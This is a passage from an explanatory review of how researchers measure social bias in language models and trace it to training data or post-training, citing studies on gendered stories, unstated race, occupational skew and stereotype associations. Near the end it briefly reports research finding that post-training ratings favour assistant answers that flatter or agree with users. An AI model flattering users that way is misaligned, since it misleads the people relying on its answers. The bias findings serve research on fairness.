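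To test whether chance could explain the overall pattern, the researchers shuffled the labels "son" and "daughter" 2,000 times among stories with otherwise identical prompts, and compared the real difference with the shuffled ones. They also corrected for the number of word types they tested. Pooled over the models, stories prompted with "son" had more agency words and fewer communion words than those prompted with "daughter", for every storyteller and every country. The balance between the two types of words shifted the same way in all 15 models with enough usable stories, though the shift was too small to be certain in Mistral 7B. The researchers did not use a paraphrase baseline, but general sensitivity to wording is an unlikely explanation because it would not be expected to shift so many models in the same direction.

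It is less certain that readers would notice the difference. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories and largely agreed. Their ratings of warmth matched the counts of communion words fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlations for agency (0.25) and ability (0.04) were weak enough to be due to chance. A story can show a girl solving a problem without using any of the counted words. The 6.7% difference in communion words is therefore better evidence of how the stories read than the 8.5% difference in agency words. The counts also cover every character in a story, and the hero of a story for a daughter may not be a girl.

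Muthukumarana and colleagues also looked for the cause inside one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. A simple program could identify from the model's internal numbers whether the prompt mentioned a son or a daughter, with at least 99.75% accuracy. To test whether those numbers caused the difference in the stories' wording, the researchers took the model's internal state at the last token of a daughter prompt and inserted it at the same place in a son prompt, and vice versa. They did this at three depths in the model and compared the results with random changes of the same size. None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant effect.

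The uncertainty ranges are narrow enough to rule out any one of these states carrying the whole difference. In this model, stories for sons normally had about 9 fewer communion words per 1,000 than stories for daughters, and the replacements moved the rate by at most about 3 beyond the effect of a random change. But the experiment does not show that the internal information is irrelevant, because the researchers left the states for earlier prompt tokens unchanged, including those for the word "son" or "daughter", and the model could still use them while writing the story.

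The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether these models stereotype more or less than parents or published authors do. Its standard is that a child's gender alone should not narrow the activities and roles that stories offer. By that standard, a consistent difference is a concern even if human storytellers show the same one.

### Traits that people leave unstated

Swap tests assume that both versions of a text are equally natural. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, argue that this assumption often fails for race. American writers tend to mention that a president or a cartoonist is Black, but not that one is White. Linguists call the mentioned trait "marked" and the omitted one "unmarked". A template that produces "a Black cartoonist" and "a White cartoonist" therefore pairs an ordinary phrase with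 an unusual one, "a White cartoonist".

The researchers filled such templates with the names of six racial groups and had models from several families classify the results as positive, neutral or negative. One template was "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics", a plain definition. For each group, they calculated how often the models wrongly labelled a positive or neutral text as negative, and subtracted the average for all groups. Many of the models made this mistake more often than average with texts about White people, and several did so with texts about African Americans too.

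Kohankhaki and colleagues think this apparent bias against White people is more likely a reaction to the unusual wording, but they present that as a hypothesis. They did not count phrases in a training corpus or test the templates with no race named, and adding the plain phrase "a cartoonist" would help. If their explanation is right, naming the race as White should change a model's label more than it changes what an American reader imagines. Alternatively, people may mostly write "White" when they discuss racism or conflict. The models would then have learned a real association with the word, but it would not show how they treat White people in ordinary text.

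The problem may be shrinking, since the largest gap between two groups in wrongly negative labels averaged 20.7 percentage points for Llama 2 13B but 2.0 for the newer Llama 3 8B. The bedtime stories largely avoid the problem because "son" and "daughter" are both everyday words. It is harder to avoid when asking what would have happened to a Black senator if he had been White. A tester can signal race with names instead, but names also suggest age and class.

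When a text leaves a trait out, what a model assumes about it can be biased, and a swap test cannot detect this because it states the trait in both versions. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story about a talking animal, such as a bear or a mouse, whose gender the prompt did not mention. The animal was masculine in 40.6% of 23,800 stories and feminine in 2.2%. In the rest, the models wrote "it" or "they", or repeated the animal's name.

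When 1,327 people completed a nearly identical story, 39.9% made the animal masculine and 13.4% made it feminine. The respondents were mostly readers of one online magazine, so they don't represent the public. When the animal was given a gender, it was feminine in about 5% of the models' stories and 25% of the people's. A model could treat "she-bear" and "he-bear" identically in a swap test and still almost never write about a female bear unprompted. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to make models neutral contributed to this, but they couldn't rule out differences in training text or design.

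### Short tests and long texts

Many bias tests give a model a short fragment such as "nurse is" and record the probability that the next word is male or female. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) examined whether such tests predict bias in longer texts. They gave nine models the short test for 40 occupations, then had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary customers, and passages for people learning English, each about a person in one of those occupations.

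They scored bias in three ways. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split between men and women, in either direction. Skew is the average lead of men over women. The stereotype score is the average lead of the more common gender in each occupation. Two hypothetical models show why one score is not enough.

| | Nurses who are men | Engineers who are men | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
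|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 90% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Model 1 follows the stereotype perfectly and has no overall preference for men. Model 2 makes almost everyone a man.

The short test did not correlate significantly with the longer texts on any of these measures. Choosing the model that scored as least biased on the short test was no better than choosing at random. An earlier version of the study, by Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), includes an example with three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The middle size did best on all three of that version's short tests but did not have the lowest stereotype score on any of the longer tasks.

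The study covers only gender and occupation, and with only nine models it could easily miss a moderate correlation. But results on one longer task did not predict results on another well either. A model that assigned jobs evenly in bedtime stories might not do so in language lessons. This suggests that length isn't the only problem, and that bias measured in one kind of writing is weak evidence about bias in another. The same caution applies to what-if answers, since none of these tasks involves saying what would have happened. A tester who cares about alternative histories or careers has to run the swap on those questions.

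### Searching for associations that nobody chose to test

A swap test finds only the differences the tester thinks to look for. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) searched more widely. Each prompt gave the main character one trait, such as a low income, and a situation, such as a job interview, and left everything else to the model. Combining 79 traits with 36 situations produced 2,844 stories per language for each model, or about 650,000 across 23 models and ten languages. Three other models then read each story and recorded the character's age, religion, job and other traits.

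The researchers looked for traits that occurred together more often than chance would explain, correcting for the very large number of tests. They also required a "lift" of at least 2, where

lift = share of characters with trait B among those with trait A ÷ share with trait B among all characters.

In their online summary, Le Jeune and colleagues report a lift of 2.7 between having only a basic education and working in manual trades, a pair that met the criteria in all 23 models. For example, the lift would be 2.7 if 10% of all characters worked in manual trades but 27% of those with only a basic education did.

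The search produced 1,580 associations, many of them unremarkable, such as children being students. 247 British participants rated whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. Of the 784 associations that appeared when the researchers pooled all languages, 118 counted as harmful. Every model made non-binary characters disproportionately likely to work in the arts, and ten models made high earners disproportionately likely to be Jewish. Each model had between 20 and 45 harmful associations, and stronger models did not have fewer. Claude Opus 4.6 had at least 20, even though it scores 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used set of questions about stereotypes.

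Models often produced different stereotypes when writing in another language. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages, so a test in English alone would miss many of them. Telling models to avoid stereotypical depictions reduced harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

The lift threshold makes the search miss small differences. The 8.5% difference in agency words is a ratio of 1.085, far below the threshold of 2. Traits with few possible values also rarely reach the threshold. If a trait had two values, each appearing in half of the prompts, the lift could not exceed 2 even if every nurse in the stories belonged to one group.

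An association in these stories may also come from a trait other than the one in the prompt. In 12 models, Christian characters were unusually likely to have only a basic education. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that "Christian" in English stories often led the models to write about working-class immigrants from Latin America, in which case the association would mainly concern immigrants. They cannot separate these explanations with their data, but a swap test could help if every prompt said the character grew up in Ohio and only the religion changed. If the difference in education disappeared, that would support their suspicion.

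### What a difference between paired outputs shows

If a difference persists over many pairs and is larger than what harmless edits produce, it shows that the wording of the trait affects this model's answers to this kind of request. The effect is a bias only if the answer should not change. A model that suggests a pregnancy test for a woman with abdominal pain but not for a man is using the patient's sex correctly. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore evaluated such cases separately in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They trained models with a reward that compares the answers to two matched prompts. This reduced differences between demographic groups without lowering overall quality, and the models still adapted their answers when the trait was relevant.

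A difference between the two answers doesn't show that either is false, since a lower salary for Helen than for Henry could agree with official pay statistics. If the answers match, the model may still have a bias that affects both, such as assuming that every mayor of a mining town would put jobs before miners' health.

A paired test also doesn't show where a difference comes from. Demir and colleagues found that standard post-training methods, such as reinforcement learning, can improve answers overall while increasing the differences in quality between demographic groups. Comparing the answers for Helen and Henry before and after post-training would show how much that stage added to the difference.

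## Whether the skew comes from the training data

Suppose a model's what-if answers are consistently more favorable to a town run by Henry Price than to one run by Helen Price. Anyone who says the model is reproducing a bias in its training data is also claiming that the corpus contained the same difference. On a third view, that claim is wrong for some of the biases people observe, because training can also strengthen an association, weaken it or create a new one. If women made up 20% of the mine managers in a corpus, their share in the model's stories could match that figure, exceed it or fall below it.

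| Women among mine managers in the model's stories | What training did |
|---|---|
| 20% | Passed the skew on |
| 5% | Amplified it |
| 40% | Suppressed part of it |
| 70% | Added a skew in the other direction |

The word "reproduce" is accurate only in the 20% case. There is good reason to expect the other cases, because post-training rewards answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. Answers can get high ratings even if their proportions don't occur anywhere in the training text.

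### Women and men at work

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced gender bias about occupations from the training data to the finished assistant. They used OLMo 7B, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, also publishes the training text. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled up to 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in sentences that mentioned the job. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations. They then had the model write about people in the same jobs, before and after post-training.

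Before post-training, the model's texts followed the corpus closely but exaggerated its skew. The average occupation was 25 percentage points away from an even split in the corpus and 35 in the model's texts. The sampling settings made little difference, so a low temperature can't explain the exaggeration. The counting method may explain some of it, because the researchers discarded generated texts that contained both male and female words, whereas a corpus sentence about a doctor and his wife would add to both counts.

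After post-training, the assistant over-represented women in most occupations, although both sets of post-training data contained more male words than female ones. Thaler and colleagues point to the second set, which pairs preferred answers with rejected ones that were more skewed towards men. Training on such pairs makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so a model can learn to write about women more often than either kind of answer does.

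The strongest case for the third view comes from a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted four versions of the model, saved at successive stages of training, to write short life stories of workers in 15 occupations. When the prompt didn't mention gender, the odds that the story was about a woman rose from each stage to the next.

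| Stage of post-training | Odds of a woman, compared with the model before post-training |
|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 2.31 times |
| Learning from preferred and rejected answers | 2.77 times |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 times |

If half of the original model's stories about an occupation were about women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to about 76%. In the example answers, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, a split of about 52 to 48. Most mentions of the 15 occupations in those examples were male.

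The change of prompt may account for part of the first jump, because the original model needed an opening to continue, while the later versions received instructions. The later versions all received the same instructions, but the uncertainty ranges for their figures overlap widely. Gadhia and colleagues counted words only in the data for the first stage, so the preferred and rejected answers might explain some of the later rise.

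Post-training changed the overall number of women but left the differences between jobs largely in place. Over all four versions, compared with an artist, the odds of a woman were 8.2 times as high for a secretary and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter. A plausible explanation is that the models inherited these differences from their training data. In a what-if story, such a model might have a woman running the town's clinic and still make every carpenter a man.

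Post-training also affected stories about men and women differently when the prompt did state the worker's gender. The content of stories about men became more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations depending on the stage. For stories about women, the gain was 0.27 standard deviations after the first stage and indistinguishable from zero after the later ones. Before post-training, the stories about women had been slightly more varied than those about men.

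### Counting words that occur together

Counts of "he" and "she" near a job title are easy to compare. Other stereotypes require a correction for how common the words are, because a frequent word will often appear near a group's name by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) makes this correction. For a group word u and a trait word v, it is

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) ÷ (P(u) × P(v)) ],

where P(u, v) is the probability that a passage contains both words, and P(u) and P(v) are the probabilities that it contains each of them. A value of 0 means that they occur together as often as chance would predict. Each additional point means twice as often.

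In a hypothetical corpus of a million passages, 10,000 (1%) mention Italy. If words appeared together only by chance, about 1% of the passages containing any other word would mention Italy too.

| | "Lazy" | "Diligent" |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with the word | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected to mention Italy by chance | 20 | 10 |
| Actually mention Italy | 40 | 5 |
| PMI with "Italy" | log₂ 2 = 1 | log₂ 0.5 = −1 |

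The difference, 1 − (−1) = 2, measures how much more strongly this corpus associates Italy with "lazy" than with "diligent". To check for the same association in a model, a researcher compares two sentences that differ only in that word, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The model prefers the sentence to which it assigns the higher probability, adjusted for length. If pairs with a larger PMI difference also tend to show a stronger preference for the stereotype, the model has probably learned some of its preferences from such patterns in the text.

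PMI doesn't measure what a passage means. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that the words most typical of sentences about Arab people on the web were mostly names such as "Palestinian" and "Syrian". Stereotypes such as "terrorist" and "generosity" stood out only after a program had sorted the sentences by whether they presented the group negatively or positively. A sentence denying that every white person is racist also adds to the count of "white" and "racist" appearing together. A weak match between PMI and a model's preferences could therefore mean that the count missed something in the corpus.

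### When stereotyped preferences appear

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to use this method. It scored more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) on two collections of matched sentences, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

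In OLMo 2 1B, a billion-parameter model, the scores rose most sharply within the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was also quickly improving at predicting ordinary text. Yahia and colleagues compared the preferences with the corpus by counting how often the words in each pair occurred within 40 words of each other in a sample of the training text. The untrained model's preferences were unrelated to these counts. From the 2,000th training step onwards, the correlation was positive and statistically significant on both collections, even after correcting for word frequency and sentence length. The same happened in Pythia 1B, which was trained on a different corpus.

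The match between the model and the corpus appears as the model learns, which is good evidence that models pick up stereotypes from text. It is still only a correlation, and words that occur together may also share other features the model has learned.

The scores are harder to interpret because a model can start training with a score other than 50%. Before any training, Pythia 1B preferred the stereotyped sentence in 44% of all CrowS-Pairs and in only 27% of those about religion. An untrained network has learned nothing about religions, so these figures must come from accidents of wording and of the network's random starting values. Pre-training raised the religion score by 13 points, to 40%. Because that is still below 50%, it would look like a preference against stereotypes to a reader who didn't know the starting score.

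Post-training changed these preferences little. The stereotyped preference about professions grew 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9.7% stronger in Qwen2.5, but 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2. In these models, which have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, Yahia and colleagues disrupted the internal processing of the group word, then restored it piece by piece to see which parts brought the preference back. Pieces taken from the model before post-training worked about as well in the post-trained version as that version's own pieces, and the reverse was also true. The post-trained models had evidently kept much of the internal processing learned in pre-training.

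This doesn't contradict the rise in female characters in OLMo 3's stories. A model can keep favouring the same one of two given sentences even as training changes which characters it chooses for its own stories. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) also identified pre-training as the main source of 32 cognitive biases, but these are systematic errors of judgement rather than stereotypes about groups.

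### The same text and different biases

Models trained on the same text can end up with different biases, which suggests that they do not simply copy their corpus. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order in which it processes the text. Their overall scores on CrowS-Pairs varied by 3.94 points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points, from 45.83% to 65.28%.

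That range of 19.44 points corresponds to just 14 pairs, because CrowS-Pairs has only 72 about physical appearance. Chance alone could produce a similar range. If a coin landed heads 57% of the time, matching the models' average score, the percentage of heads would typically vary by about 18 points across ten sets of 72 tosses. On the 320 pairs about gender, the ten models varied by 4.38 points. The training text seems to determine a model's average tendency much more than its preference on any particular pair, so a finding about a single stereotype in a single model may not hold after retraining on identical data.

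Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 one-billion-parameter models trained on different selections of text. Removing Reddit from one corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but raised the race score on one test and lowered it on the other. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. A model trained on a mixture of two corpora scored higher on StereoSet than models trained on either corpus alone.

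These results are evidence against the idea that each source adds a fixed amount of bias, but chance could explain some of them. The researchers used one seed for each selection of text, and changing the seed alone moved the race scores of the smaller Pythia models by 6.69 points on CrowS-Pairs and 4.26 on StereoSet. Removing Reddit changed the overall scores by less than a point. The two tests also use different sentences about race, so a real change in the model could raise one score and lower the other.

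### A hospital model that departs from its notes

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, reports the most direct challenge to the idea that the skew comes from the training data. ClinicalBERT predicts missing words and was trained on patient notes from a Boston hospital. Soetan gave it 98 sentences from those notes with a word hidden, described the patient by race and gender, and compared the probability of words such as "agitated" with their probability when the patient was a White man.

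For each significant difference, Soetan compared how often the word appeared in the notes of patients of that race and in those of White patients. A result counted as a contradiction if the model and the notes differed in opposite directions. Of 32 significant results, 21 (65.6%) were contradictions. For instance, "refused" occurred 15.38 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 7.75 times in White patients' notes, but the model assigned it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man. Soetan calls this amplification, though reversal would be a better word.

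A model that copied the notes should produce few contradictions, but the comparison has serious weaknesses.

- It ignores the size of differences. "Agitated" occurred 4.62 times per 10,000 words for Black patients and 4.38 times for White patients, practically the same, yet a lower probability for Black patients counts as a contradiction.
- The samples appear to be tiny. The rates for Asian patients are all multiples of about 4.76 per 10,000 words, which is what one gets by counting a few words in a sample of 2,100. One more mention could reverse some of the comparisons.
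- The paper gives two sets of rates for "compliance". In one, the word is more common for Black patients, and in the other for White patients.
- Race came from hospital records, whether or not the notes mentioned it. A model can only link "refused" to the word "Black" if the text gives some sign of the patient's race.

If the directions were random, 21 or more contradictions out of 32 would occur about 5.5% of the time. The audit lists only 17 of the significant results, so readers can't check the full count.

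Even a flawless audit of ClinicalBERT would provide little evidence about current assistants. The model dates from 2019 and builds on BERT, which Google trained on books and Wikipedia, so an association that the model shows but the hospital notes lack could come from that earlier text. ClinicalBERT predicts one hidden word from the words on both sides and doesn't write whole answers. It also wasn't post-trained as an assistant, which is the stage when the OLMo models changed most in whom they wrote about.

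### Simulated people after post-training

Persona prompts offer another way to separate the effects of pre-training and post-training. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared the spread of simulated answers to the World Values Survey with the spread of real answers within each of 12 countries, using a ratio that equals 1 when the two are the same. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio was 1.22 before post-training and 0.59 after one stage of post-training, in which the model imitated example answers. That stage raised the share of correct predictions by only 0.9 percentage points. The ratio stayed at about 0.6 after later stages.

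The model had evidently learned enough variety from the corpus, and post-training removed about half of it. This supports the earlier suspicion that post-training causes much of the flattening within groups. However, a ratio above 1 doesn't indicate accuracy, and some of the original model's extra variety was probably error.

Training on survey answers didn't restore the spread in Ziaei's study. The most accurate model had a ratio of 0.50 overall and only 0.11 for Nigeria. Skobelev and colleagues found that such training can bring the variety in a model's answers close to that in people's. The training method may explain part of the conflict, because Ziaei's model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and this training doesn't reward a model for matching the share of people who gave each answer.

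Post-training can also turn a model that understates group differences into one that exaggerates them. On the Pew survey questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, the differences between groups in the models' answers were about 70% of their real size before post-training and about twice their real size afterwards. The post-trained models' answers repeated word pairs 8 to 14 times as much, even at a high temperature of 1.5. If this holds for other models, the over-determination that researchers find in assistants may come more from post-training than from the corpus. But the two versions of each model needed different prompts, as in Ziaei's study, and this difference could account for some of the change.

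There is less evidence that post-training makes simulated people more agreeable. Ziaei cites research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that the human ratings used in post-training favour answers that flatter or agree with the user. That finding is about how assistants treat users, and an assistant could flatter a user while still portraying a quarrelsome farmer convincingly. OLMo 3's life stories were less positive in tone after post-training, possibly because the instructions to the post-trained versions asked for the worker's challenges as well as their ambitions.

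### Changing the corpus and asking again

The best way to find out whether text causes a bias is to change the text and retrain the model. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) did this in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, using small models that fill in missing words. The models were trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13. Training one takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

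In one experiment, researchers followed every sentence containing a gendered word with a gender-reversed copy. This made the corpus 59% larger, so they also trained a model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates. The gender-reversed copies clearly reduced the preference for stereotyped sentences, while the plain duplicates reduced it only slightly, and this result held across four random seeds. In another experiment, deleting toxic sentences reduced bias more than deleting the same number of harmless ones.

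These experiments show that changing the corpus can change bias, at least in small models. But none of the studies of where bias comes from asked what-if questions. Trhlik and colleagues measured bias with CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, as Yahia and colleagues did, and the others scored filled blanks, survey answers or stories about workers. Scores on matched sentences are a poor substitute for what-if questions, because Le Jeune and colleagues found harmful associations in stories written by models that do almost perfectly on older fairness tests.

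To close this gap, researchers could start by editing the passages about mine managers in two copies of a corpus. In one copy, they would change half of the male managers into women, with names and pronouns to match. In the other, they would make the same number of edits without changing anyone's gender. Reversing every gendered word in the corpus wouldn't work, because a model trained on it would use "she" the way other models use "he".

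Researchers would then train several models on each version of the training data, using different seeds, and give half of the models the same post-training. Every model would answer the same questions, such as how a town would have fared if its mine had stayed open, or how a strike would have ended if the manager had been a woman.

| Result | Likely source of the skew |
|---|---|
| More women manage the mine only in models trained on the edited passages | Those passages |
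| Managers stay male whichever corpus the model learned from | Related text, such as passages about other bosses or miners |
| Managers differ between the corpora before post-training but not afterwards | Post-training determines the final answer |

The strike question would show whether the edits also change how women in charge behave in the models' answers. The answers might put more women in charge and still have them settle every dispute through kindness.

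*Rewriting History* (2025) proposes a method for studying how interventions on training data affect a model's behaviour, but no study appears to have asked what-if questions of models trained on altered corpora. One obstacle is cost, because the models that are cheap to retrain are too weak for such questions. Many of the early checkpoints that Yahia and colleagues tested couldn't give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question. It would be cheaper to continue pre-training a capable open model on the altered passages. That would show whether new text can change a model's what-if answers, but not whether the original corpus produced its current answers.
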